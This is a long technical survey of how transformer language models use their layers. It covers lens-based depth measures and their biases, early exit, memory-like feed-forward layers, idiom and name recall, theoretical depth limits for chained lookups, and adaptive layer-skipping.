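Only a test that stops the model early can show that stopping is harmless. For the current token alone, such a test adds nothing to the lens, because an early exit outputs the same token that the lens decodes. The early-exit experiments of Gupta and colleagues are limited to this case and report how often the top candidate at each layer matches the final one. Lioubashevski and colleagues also compare exit rules. Their rule, a classifier that detects when the top candidate has settled, reached 40.0%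 accuracy on the next word with a speed-up of 1.19, against 35.9% and 1.13 for a rule based on the gap between the top two probabilities. However, they still computed the hidden states of the later layers, so their test doesn't show how gaps in the cache would affect later tokens.

A full test would let the model stop early, have it generate the rest of the text from the resulting cache, and compare the complete outputs. Zheng and colleagues found that storing keys and values even for skipped layers can improve quality, so some of the damage from skipping occurs at later tokens, where a measure based on a single position can't detect it.

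### Near ties

In the example, "cup" looks like a deep token by the saturation measure, yet the last layer moved its logit relative to that of "mug" by only 0.08, from 0.04 behind to 0.04 ahead. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.97 and its closest rival 0.001, the gap between their logits is 6.9, so changing the top candidate would take a shift more than eighty times as large.

The saturation measure links uncertainty to measured depth by construction. Most layers add something to the hidden state, and even small additions shift the logits a little. These small shifts can change the top token at any layer up to the last if the final distribution has near ties at the top, but not if one token is far ahead. So even if a model did equally difficult computation for every token, the measure would tend to assign greater depth to the uncertain ones.

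Baldock and colleagues report a similar relationship for images, with a correlation of −0.70 between prediction depth and the gap between the top two logits in one of their networks. The correlation could also arise because hard images both have small gaps and really need more layers. To investigate the link, the researchers trained a network with a loss that doesn't reward large gaps. Its average gap was about 0.0002, compared with 16 under ordinary training, and its hidden states grouped the training images correctly by class only in the last layers. This fits the idea that small gaps go with late predictions, but the researchers also changed the optimisation method and learning rate, and they acknowledge that many unknowns may have contributed.

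Entropy only partly reflects how close the top two tokens are. A near tie between "cup" and "mug" has only about 1 bit of entropy. A distribution with 0.2 on one token and 0.001 on each of 800 others has 8.4 bits, but its top token leads by 5.3 in logits, so later layers are unlikely to change it. Very low entropy does rule out a tie, so the most certain tokens are always protected from late changes, while uncertain ones often aren't. A correlation between entropy and saturation depth is therefore evidence of extra work only after controlling for the gap between the top two logits.

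### Peaked and flat distributions

A distance-based measure avoids this problem. In the example, the change from layer 7 to layer 8 is 0.0003 bits, far too small to affect the settling depth. But this measure is biased in the opposite direction.

Suppose an early layer spreads its probability evenly over 64 tokens. If the final distribution puts all its probability on one of them, such as "Obama", the divergence between the early and final distributions is 0.94 bits, and the token is far from settled. If the final distribution is instead spread evenly over 32 of the 64, like the first names after "My neighbour's name is", the divergence is only 0.31 bits. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the neighbour's name counts as settled at this early layer, although later layers still have to eliminate half the candidates.

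The vague distributions of early layers resemble a flat final distribution, so they can come within the threshold of it without much change. When the final distribution is peaked, a layer comes within the threshold only once it gives the right token a good share of the probability. All else being equal, settling depth therefore tends to make uncertain tokens look shallow and certain ones look deep. If certain tokens still settle earlier in a real model, that is better evidence of a link between certainty and depth than the same finding measured by saturation would be.

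### Bias in the lens

Faults in the lens also affect every measure based on it. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that the logit lens gives each token with the average in the final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. In some other models, including BLOOM, the lens's top candidate was often the input token for more than half the layers. Chen and colleagues use the plain logit lens, so some of the late settling they measure might come from a change in how the model represents a prediction it had formed much earlier.

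The tuned lens corrects much of this. Using it, Gupta and colleagues found that very common tokens such as "the" dominate the top candidates in early layers. But common tokens also contribute more to the lens's training loss, so the lens might have learned them well and rare tokens badly, which would make the low depth of common tokens an artefact. To check this, they trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B and reduced the loss contribution of "the", which makes up 4–5% of the corpus, to a thousandth of its usual amount, similar to that of much rarer words. "The" was still the second most common top candidate in the early layers.

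The check makes it unlikely that frequent updates alone explain the pattern, although it covers only one token. It doesn't show that the model has used the context to predict "the". If a hidden state contained no useful information, a tuned lens could do no better than output the average of the model's final distributions, which ranks the most common tokens highest. "The" would then have a first rank-1 layer of 1 whenever it was the final choice. This affects the saturation layer less, because the guess has to stay on top through all the later layers.

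Lioubashevski and colleagues prefer the logit lens for a different reason. They argue that the tuned lens pulls predictions towards the final output, which could hide the changes among lower-ranked candidates that they were studying.

### Saturation below first place

One study extended saturation to every rank by defining the $k$-th saturation layer as the one after which the token in place $k$ no longer changes. In GPT2-XL, on 60,000 tokens of news text, first place tended to become fixed first, then second place, and so on down to fifth. The study excluded tokens whose first place was still changing in the last 15% of layers, which removes many of the near ties. It measured the order with a version of Kendall's tau that equals 1 if the places saturate strictly in order and counts two places saturating at the same layer as a disagreement. The average was 0.187, a moderate tendency but higher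 than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings. Vision and speech models had a similar tendency.

GPT2-XL with random weights also tended to settle its best answer before its second best. The average was lower, at 0.082, but still above chance. An untrained network has no learned strategy, so the order alone isn't evidence of one.

Lioubashevski and colleagues attribute the order in which the ranks settle to the architecture, and suggest that the model works through the ranks as separate tasks. A simple classifier predicted from the hidden state which place would be fixed next, with 91% accuracy in the trained model (chance was 20%) and 86% in the untrained one (chance was 33%). The order may have a simpler explanation. Among many random scores, the gaps tend to be widest at the top; if the scores have an exponential tail, the expected gap below place $k$ is proportional to $1/k$. First place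 also has a neighbor on only one side. If each layer changed the scores slightly at random, the lower places would therefore keep changing for longer, even if the model never switched between tasks. Training roughly doubles the effect, so random changes may not explain all of it.

Stopping at the saturation layer preserves the greedy choice, but the ranking below it may still be changing, which matters for sampling. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, its second token was right 32% of the time if second place had been fixed for at least seven layers, and 17% of the time if second place was still changing in the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers improve the lower ranks. But a second token that became fixed early probably also had a clear lead over the third, and tokens with a clear lead are more often right.

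## How stored names and phrases are retrieved

Measures of depth show at which layer an answer becomes readable, but not why "Obama" should become readable earlier than "391". The usual explanation is that a model completes a stored phrase by looking it up, which takes few steps. The number of steps depends on how much of the text the lookup has to use.

### Word pairs

The simplest lookup uses only the current token and takes the direct path from its embedding to the output matrix $W$. If $W_E$ is the table of embeddings, with one column per token, the logits from this path are the matching column of

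$$W\,W_E$$

leaving normalisation aside. This product has one entry for every ordered pair of tokens, so it can act as a table of which token tends to follow which. In a full model the layers supply much of the same information, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that the direct path often helps with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers.

For GPT-2, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries, far more than the embedding and output matrices could set independently. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for both, so the direct path gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". The model needs at least one layer to score the two orders differently.

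In trained models, the ability to predict the next token from the current one alone seems to come mostly from the first layer. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, froze the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models and searched for a small subset of the layers' weights that can do this when the others are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, a subset containing 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave surprisals that correlated at 0.96 with those from word-pair frequencies, compared with 0.63 for the complete model. The largest share of the subset was in the first layer's feed-forward network. In complete models, the first layer also turns the hidden state sharply towards a representation of the next token. The same search finds weaker subsets in networks with random weights, so finding one proves little by itself, but removing the subset from a trained model severely damaged its predictions.

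Predicting "Obama" after "Barack" may need only about one layer. Most phrases need more context. Thousands of words can follow "by", and only the preceding words "play it" point to "ear". Elhage and colleagues show that a single attention layer adds patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A changes how likely C is after B. So "play" can make "ear" more likely after "by", but it would also do so in "the play was written by". To complete the idiom reliably, the model must respond to the whole phrase "play it by".

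### Feed-forward layers as memories

The feed-forward network can react to combinations once attention has brought the earlier tokens together in one hidden state. Its output is a sum over the entries of its long middle vector:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the input hidden state, $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, $v_i$ is the corresponding row of the second, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret each pair as a memory, with $k_i$ as its key and $v_i$ as its value. (These are separate from the keys and values in attention.) The key matches a pattern in the text, and a strong match gives the value a large weight. The value has the same length as a hidden state, so multiplying it by the output matrix gives a score for every token. If a key matches "play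 it by" with a weight of 3, and its value gives "ear" a score of 2, the memory adds 6 to the logit of "ear", again ignoring normalisation.

Geva and colleagues checked what the keys match in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, which has 4,096 memories per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 training texts that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to describe what the texts had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, most were surface patterns, such as texts ending in "substitutes", which one key in the first layer matched. In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns concerned meaning, such as texts being about television shows. Since a set phrase is a surface pattern, this suggests that a model could detect it in the lower layers.

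For each memory, Geva and colleagues compared the value's top token with the token that followed in the text that best matched the key. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5%, nearly 9,000 times the rate expected by chance. So the values that visibly raise the next token are in the upper layers, even though the keys that match surface patterns are mostly in the lower ones. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may use different coordinates, which the output matrix can't decode. Another possibility is that lower memories only mark that a phrase is present, and later layers use that information to predict a token.

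A phrase rarely corresponds to a single memory. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every memory's top token. When the layer's top token matched a memory's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

In roughly a third of cases, the top candidate in the bottom few layers already matched the model's final output. This is weak evidence that the output is settled early, since the match may disappear in later layers or may occur only because the word is common.

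### The idiom experiment

Haviv and colleagues traced how language models retrieve idioms across their layers. They wanted idioms whose last word a model could not guess from a word pair or other fragment. They therefore removed an idiom if it was short, if at least three of four language models could predict its last word from a fragment of one to four words, or if its last word was close in meaning to an earlier word, as in "take it or leave it".

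The researchers tested GPT-2 medium and large, with 24 and 36 layers, and two sizes of BERT, a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. BERT-base completed 230 of the 814 idioms and BERT-large completed 305, both fewer than either GPT-2 model. The researchers then applied the logit lens after each layer and recorded the rank and probability of the token the model finally chose. They averaged these separately for memorised idioms, idioms the model got wrong, and Wikipedia passages of similar length.

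Memorised idioms went through two phases. In the first, which Haviv and colleagues call candidate promotion, the token rose to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed low. In GPT-2 large, the average rank kept improving until layer 20, when the average probability was still below 0.1. In the second phase, confidence boosting, the probability rose steeply and ended above 0.6 in all four models. For the other two groups, it rose more gradually, to about 0.2, and the phases were much less distinct.

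After the first layer, the memorised tokens were further from the top of the model's ranking than tokens in other text. Their average rank was about 6,000 in GPT-2 medium, compared with 3,000 for the other text, and 3,000 in GPT-2 large, compared with 1,500. Rare words are unlikely to explain much of this difference, because a token's frequency correlated only weakly with its starting rank (−0.22 and −0.18 in the two models). Haviv and colleagues suggest that word pairs help the model predict ordinary text from the start, whereas predicting an idiom requires the whole prompt.

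This result fits poorly with the claim that memorised continuations are retrieved in early layers, since layer 20 of 36 is past the middle. However, a few slow tokens can greatly raise the average rank. If 99 tokens are at rank 0 (first place) and one is at rank 6,000, the average is 60. When the researchers grouped GPT-2 medium's memorised idioms by their paths through the layers, 55% fell into a group that started at a low rank. The correct token for a typical idiom may therefore reach first place well before the average rank gets close to 0.

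The comparison also doesn't separate memorisation from confidence. Any prediction that ends with a high probability must gain it at some point in the layers, so a steep rise partly reflects confidence, whatever its source. A better control would be tokens that the model predicts just as confidently by copying from the prompt or applying grammar. Haviv and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell memorised idioms from the others. Classifiers that used the probabilities from every layer were 84.6% accurate for GPT-2 medium and 84.0% for GPT-2 large, compared with 79.5% and 83.3% for those that used only the final probability. The earlier layers' probabilities therefore added a little information in GPT-2 medium and almost none in GPT-2 large.

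To test whether the early layers cause the recall, the researchers zeroed memories in GPT-2 medium's feed-forward networks while it completed 100 memorised idioms. In up to three neighbouring layers at a time, they zeroed either the ten memories that contributed most in each layer or all the others. When they zeroed all but the top ten, the share of changed predictions fell sharply over the first ten layers. In the first layer alone, the intervention changed every prediction and pushed the right token below rank 6,000. In the upper layers, it rarely changed the token but could lower its probability by up to 33%.

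These results support the idea of two phases, because damage to early layers changes the answer, while damage to late layers mostly reduces confidence. They don't show that early layers matter more for recall than for other predictions, since the researchers tested the damage only on memorised idioms. Chang and Bergen's results suggest that the first layer matters for almost any text.

Haviv and colleagues found the same two phases for facts, such as a person's native language. GPT-2 medium completed 786 of 17,855 factual statements, and the probability of the completion rose quickly from about layer 16 of 24. But it fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. The researchers attribute this drop to statements with several good continuations, and 82 of the 100 they checked had more than one correct answer among the top five tokens. An exit rule would therefore measure higher confidence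 at layer 22 than at the final layer.

### The right token leads before the model is confident

Ideally, a model would exit as soon as the right token becomes the top candidate, but most exit rules depend on confidence. If the top candidate has a probability of at most $p$, the entropy of the distribution is at least $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. At layer 20 of GPT-2 large, the top probability for idioms averages below 0.1, so the average entropy is above 3.3 bits. A rule that used only entropy could hardly distinguish "play it by" from a sentence that many words could continue.

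Suppose an idiom's last word becomes the top candidate at layer 20 of 36 and stays there. Stopping at that layer would save 44% of the layers and leave the greedy choice unchanged. If the word's probability passed 0.5 only at layer 32, a confidence rule with that threshold would save 11%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would let the idiom exit earlier, but it would also let many ordinary tokens exit before their top candidate had settled. A rule that detects when the top candidate has settled, like the classifier of Lioubashevski and colleagues, could in principle save some of the 12 layers between layer 20 and layer 32.

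The plain logit lens may account for some of the gap, since a tuned lens might show confidence at an earlier layer. If so, an exit rule with a trained output for each layer could also stop earlier.

The interventions don't show whether stopping at layer 20 would be safe. They disabled the feed-forward networks in at most three layers and left attention and all the other layers running, whereas an early exit would skip every layer after layer 20.

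### Recognising a name that is already in the text

Completing a name and recognising one are different tasks. The model predicts "Wales" at the position of "of" in "Diana, Princess of". Once "Wales" is in the text, the model has to represent the person at that token's position so that later tokens can use the information. Completing the name may be easy while recognising it still takes several layers.

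Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, showed the second task in Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer chat model. They ran the model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the hidden state at "Wales" after a given layer. They then ran it on a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions that ended in a placeholder, and put the hidden state in the placeholder's position at the same layer. The model continued the prompt by describing whatever the hidden state represented.

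| Hidden state taken after layer | Description the model wrote | Part of the name it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | "Wales" |
| 3 | A country in Europe | "Wales" |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns and queens consort | "Princess of Wales" |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | "Princess of Wales" |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles | The whole name |

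Retrieval therefore takes about six layers here, or 15% of the model, even for one of the best-known names in the training data. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call this process "an expensive runtime reconstruction of a static lookup table".

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a set of questions about entities. The overlap between the model's descriptions and Wikipedia's grew over the first five layers and then slowly declined. It was much lower for the least popular subjects. The decline may be an effect of the test rather than a sign that the model loses the name again. When the hidden state goes in at a later layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder, and the description can pick up traces of it.

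The method shows what the model can extract from a hidden state using its remaining layers. A state from layer 3 still passes through 37 more layers in the second prompt, but those layers can use "Diana" or "Princess" only if the state already contains them. The table is therefore good evidence for when the model combines the parts of the name at one position, but weaker evidence for when it retrieves the facts about Diana.

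The distinction affects how much computation early exit can save within a name. A system could output "Wales" after a few layers at the position of "of". If it also stopped after three layers at the position of "Wales", because a comma was the obvious next token, that position would never form a representation of Diana. The system would then have to answer a later question about her children from an incomplete representation. A position with an easy next token may therefore still need its remaining layers for later tokens.

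### Early layers and recent tokens

To assemble a name, a model mostly needs the few tokens just before the current one, and early layers seem to specialise in those. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by running a model on long texts, then again on only the last few tokens of each. At every layer, they subtracted the average hidden state, since all hidden states share a large common part. They then compared the final token's hidden states from the two runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.

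With only five tokens of context, the similarity was high in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then levelled off. Even after the first layer, it was much higher with five tokens than with only the current one, so that layer was already using the neighbouring tokens. The high early similarity is therefore not just a result of early layers having changed the hidden state very little.

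The specialisation is only partial. The similarity did not reach 1, and even with ten tokens of context it was clearly lower for punctuation and for common words such as "the" and "of". It was highest for tokens made of letters that were not common words, which are often part of a longer word or a name. The team guesses that the model has to join these fragments before it can relate them to distant text, whereas at a comma it can start collecting information from the whole clause immediately.

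The idioms in Haviv and colleagues' collection average 4.7 words, so nearly everything needed to complete one is in the nearby tokens that early layers mostly use. To predict a name that first appeared 500 tokens earlier, the model has to retrieve it from far back. Both predictions can end up with very low entropy, although only the idiom suits the early layers.

### One lookup needs a fixed number of layers

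Assembling a name takes several layers in practice, but the lookup that follows could in theory take just one, however many facts the model stores. Suppose each input $x$ has an embedding $e_x$ of length 1, each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$, and $a(x)$ is the right answer for $x$. A single matrix can store all the pairs as a sum:

$$M = \sum_x u_{a(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Multiplying it by the embedding of one input $z$ gives

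$$M e_z = u_{a(z)} + \sum_{x \neq z} (e_x \cdot e_z)\, u_{a(x)}$$

The first term is the right answer, and the other terms are noise. The noise stays small because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their dot products are close to zero.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a $d \times d$ matrix can store close to $d^2$ pairs in this way, up to logarithmic factors. The limit would be $d$ if the embeddings were exactly perpendicular. At a width of 1,600, the matrix could therefore store on the order of 2.56 million pairs instead of 1,600. They then study prompts that contain a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. One attention layer followed by a feed-forward network can answer all of these prompts correctly if the number of weights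 grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, so storing more facts requires a wider layer but no additional layers.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. It also assumes random embeddings, one right answer per question, and subjects that are single tokens. "Diana, Princess of Wales" is several tokens, so a model has to combine them before this kind of lookup can start.

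### Chained lookups need more layers

To complete the prompt "The capital of the country whose largest lake is Vänern is", a model that has not stored the whole answer must first retrieve "Sweden" and then use it to retrieve "Stockholm". Layers run in order, so the second lookup has to come after the first.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, analyse such chains with a puzzle called $k$-hop induction heads. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" goes back to the previous "a" and then moves to the "b" after it. A second hop goes from that "b" back to the previous "b" and then moves to the "c" after it.

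One might expect $k$ hops to take about $k$ layers, but Sanford and colleagues prove that

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers are enough. The number of hops can double with each layer because all positions work in parallel. If every position has found the place four hops back, it can read from that place where another four hops lead, and so reach eight hops back in one step. By the formula, one hop takes two layers, four hops take four, and sixteen take six.

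They also trained small transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 symbols. The six-layer model did well up to 16 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the four-layer model up to 4, as the formula predicts.

The proof that these depths are also necessary assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which concerns many computers that each hold a small part of the data. According to the conjecture, these computers need a number of communication rounds that grows like $\log N$ to distinguish one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$. The theorem also requires the model's width times its number of attention heads to grow more slowly than $k$, and $k$ to grow as a fixed power of the text's length, at most its square root. The model's numbers have limited precision, but each position may compute any function of its own hidden state without adding to the depth. Under these conditions,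 the required depth grows at least in proportion to $\log k$. The theorem gives no exact minimum for two or three hops in a model with thousands of dimensions.

Other results need no unproved conjecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer can't reliably apply two functions in sequence if their domain has more elements than the layer has parameters. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the idea to deeper models with a task that chains $L$ functions from the prompt. It proves that a small model can solve the task with $L+1$ layers, while a model with $L$ layers has to be far larger once the prompt is long enough. Doubling doesn't help here because each position can access only earlier text. However, the theorem only rules out $L$-layer models whose number of heads, head width and numerical precision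 have a product of at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the prompt length. For two layers and a million tokens, this limit is about 1.06, so the theorem excludes no real model.

All three results about chains concern information in the prompt. If the facts are in the weights, a model can avoid the chain by storing its end result. For example, training text that often mentions Vänern and Stockholm together could teach the model the answer directly, so that it could answer the two-step question with a single lookup.

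Trained models don't clearly use more layers for questions that take more steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers computed for future tokens. The average depth of the layers that mattered did not increase with the number of steps in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on future tokens, and those layers seemed mainly to refine the current prediction.

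One reason may be that models often fail to complete the chain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic, for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. It answered only 20% of the combined questions correctly. When they copied the hidden state that probably held the first answer into the place where the second lookup needed it, accuracy rose to 50%. They counted a question as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked, which inflates the 50% figure. Still, in some of these cases the model had both facts but failed to combine them in a single pass.

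## Which kinds of token settle early

If a model completes a stored name by lookup, the last tokens of the name should become readable at earlier layers than the first token, which the model has to select. Gupta and colleagues tested this, and also compared function words such as "the" with nouns, verbs and adjectives. They used GPT2-XL and three 32-layer models, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For every token a model output, they used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which that token ranked first.

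### Function words and content words

For ordinary text, the researchers cut paragraphs from English Wikipedia at random points, let the model predict the next word, and used a program to label that word's part of speech. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" and "a" first became the top candidate around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation were also early. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

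The early-exit test showed the same pattern. At layer 10, the top candidate matched the final prediction almost twice as often when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

Part of speech is only a rough guide to predictability, though. In one of the test's examples, the model continues "Today is a sunny" with "day", a fairly predictable noun. The 20-layer average for nouns combines such cases with nouns that dozens of others could have replaced, so it doesn't show whether nouns need more layers because they are nouns or because they are usually harder to predict.

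### Right by default

A second result from the same experiments makes the low figure for determiners less impressive. Gupta and colleagues sorted each model's vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most common account for about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten was the top candidate after layer 1 for more than 75% of the prompts, but the final choice for only about a third. The model later replaced almost 80% of these early guesses, and the range across all the models was roughly 60–80%. When the guess after layer 1 was outside the thousand most common tokens, the model replaced it nearly every time.

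By a rough estimate, nearly half of the common tokens that the model finally chooses are already ranked first after layer 1. If 75% of prompts begin with a common guess and a fifth of those guesses match the final choice, this happens in 15% of all prompts, and common tokens are the final choice in about 33%. If determiners follow the same pattern, their average first rank-1 layer of about 5 is not surprising.

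Some of these matches are luck, since a very common token is the best guess without any context, but luck probably doesn't explain all of them. "The" makes up 4–5% of the corpus, so a model that always guessed it would be right about that often, or somewhat more often when judged against greedy choices, which favour common tokens. A match rate of one in five suggests that the first layer already uses some context, such as the fact that "the" often follows "of". That would fit Chang and Bergen's finding that much of the prediction from word pairs happens in the first layer.

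Function words also came first when the researchers recorded the last crossing instead of the first, so lucky early guesses can't explain the entire difference. But a guess of "the" at layer 1 is a poor reason to stop there, since four out of five such guesses are wrong.

### Names, token by token

The evidence from names is harder to explain by default guesses, because a model that has no information about the context would not predict "York" or "City". Gupta and colleagues used MQuAKE, a collection of 9,218 facts, and split it by answer length (one, two or three tokens). They included only tokens the model predicted correctly.

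| Token the model chose | Average first rank-1 layer, Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | about 5 | about 5 |
| Content word | about 20 | about 20 |
| One-token answer | about 15 | about 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | about 25 | about 25 |

In three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model has to choose among all the places it knows. After "New" is added, only a few well-known names remain, and after "New York" there is little left to decide. The early-exit match rate, which is how often an early layer's top candidate matches the final one, also rose with each token. In the early layers, it was much higher for the last token of a two- or three-token answer than for the first.

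The averages for different positions come from different sets of answers. For three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B contributed 409 prompts at the first position, 846 at the second and 924 at the third. For two-token answers, the numbers were 353 and 2,085. Since the model got many more second tokens right than first tokens, the researchers must have supplied the correct beginning and scored each position separately. Many of the second tokens therefore belong to answers that the model could not have started correctly by itself, just as it might complete "New" with "York" without knowing where the Statue of Liberty is.

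This probably doesn't produce the gap. The sample keeps only the first tokens the model got right, which are presumably the easier ones, so first tokens should seem to settle in earlier layers than they do. Still, a comparison limited to answers the model got entirely right would be cleaner, and for GPT2-XL it could include at most 98 three-token answers.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test on wrong answers. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to find cases where a model had given a wrong name, such as "New York" for the capital of the United States, and to mark where the name ended. In all four models, the last token of a two- or three-token name again needed fewer layers than the first. So the drop in depth has to do with completing a name, whether or not the name is correct.

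Among correct answers, the first token of a name with several tokens takes more layers than a one-token name. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the name before it can begin. The wrong answers cast doubt on this explanation, because the difference disappeared among them even though the later tokens of a wrong name would also have to be anticipated. Gupta and colleagues propose that wrong names take less effort to recall. Frequency might also matter, since tokenizers tend to give common names a single token and split rare ones, and a model that hasn't learned the answer may produce a famous name instead.

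The later tokens of a name settle early only in relative terms. On average they reach the top rank at layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B, which is more than a third of the way through the model and well past the layer at which determiners do. If predicting "City" after "New York" needed only a word-pair lookup, the first layer or two should be enough. The average may be higher because a minority of names take much longer, or because the model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a name. Vicuna 13B took about six layers to do this for "Diana, Princess of Wales".

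### Finding the options before choosing one

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can separate a model's prediction of what kind of token comes next from its prediction of the exact token. This is hard to do in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples followed by a new question. In one task, the MMLU exam, the answer is A, B, C or D. In another, the model labels a film review as positive or negative.

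The valid answers rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, but the choice among them took much longer to settle. On MMLU, the top candidate in Pythia-6.9B kept changing in the later layers, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Some of this switching may reflect near ties, because a model that can't answer the exam questions is likely to give the letters similar scores.

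An experiment that didn't depend on the lens supports the division. The researchers ran the model on a film review, took the hidden state at the position where the answer was due, and copied it into the same layer and position while the model answered an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied a state from the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied one from beyond the middle layers. The later state had already fixed the kind of answer, and the remaining layers didn't reverse that. In three of the models, the change came at about the layer estimated with the tuned lens. In Llama 3 8B, the estimate was too late because near-misses such as "neutral" took up places among the top candidates.

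### Routers that choose how many layers to run

Models that can skip layers provide evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) introduces FlexiDepth, which varies the number of layers used by adding a router to each of the last 16 layers of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B Instruct. The first 16 layers always run, because earlier work had found that skipping them does more damage.

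The router gives each hidden state a score between 0 and 1, and the layer runs if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the hidden state goes through an adapter, a feed-forward network with a middle vector one-sixteenth of the usual length. The system still computes keys and values for the skipped layer. Training changes only the routers and adapters, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{\ell} g_{t\ell}\Big)^2$$

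Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, $g_{t\ell}$ is the router's score for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty on computation (0.001 by default). Because of the square, each further layer adds more to the penalty than the one before. Raising a token's total score from 4 to 5 adds 9, while raising it from 15 to 16 adds 31. In effect, the routers learn to run a layer where it improves predictions enough to offset the added penalty.

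Luo and colleagues counted the layers per token in six tasks. Three used 100 paragraphs from news articles, and three used 100 lists of five to ten two-digit numbers.

| Task | Average layers | Share of the 16 optional layers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a paragraph | 21.95 | 37% | 2.5 |
| Summarising it in a sentence | 28.65 | 79% | 4.3 |
| Continuing it | 30.27 | 89% | 3.5 |
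| Repeating a list five times | 20.09 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Adding the numbers | 22.45 | 40% | 3.8 |
| Multiplying them | 23.90 | 49% | 4.6 |

Copying and continuing both produce news prose with similar proportions of names, dates, nouns and function words, but copying uses 5.95 of the optional layers and continuing uses 14.27. The kind of word therefore can't account for the difference. Tokens in a copy are predictable because the prompt determines almost all of them, not because the model memorised them, so the result supports the idea that predictable tokens need fewer layers.

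Even when a model is copying text, the first token can take many more layers than the rest, as "B" did in the paper's example. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prefilling, since the model processes the entire prompt at that point. "B" is also the only token for which the model has no copied text to continue from.

Multiplying numbers takes fewer layers on average than summarising a paragraph because a worked calculation consists largely of copied numbers. In "78 + 43 = 121", the model copies the left side from the list and from its previous result, and has to compute only the right side. The right side took more layers than the left in addition, and consistently took all 32 in multiplication. The first number on the left also tended to take slightly more layers than the others, perhaps because the model has to determine which number to copy.

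The model still got products wrong when it ran every layer. In the printed example, it multiplied 63 by 15 correctly but gave 945 × 43 as 40,515 instead of 40,635, and the next five products were also wrong. So a high layer count doesn't mean that 32 layers are enough for the calculation.

Standard benchmarks also contain a mixture of copied and computed tokens. With the default penalty, the system skipped 10.42 layers per token on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 4.12 on MMLU. Many tokens in a written solution follow from the problem or the previous line, while an MMLU answer is a single choice. A harder task can therefore use fewer layers per token than an easier one if its answer contains more routine text.

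### What the layer counts measure

The number of layers skipped depends on the penalty $\alpha$ for using layers. On GSM8K, the system skipped an average of 3.49 layers when Luo and colleagues halved $\alpha$ and 12.53 when they doubled it. The order of the tasks is therefore more informative than any single average. Every token must also use at least 16 layers, so the experiment can't show whether an easy token needs only five.

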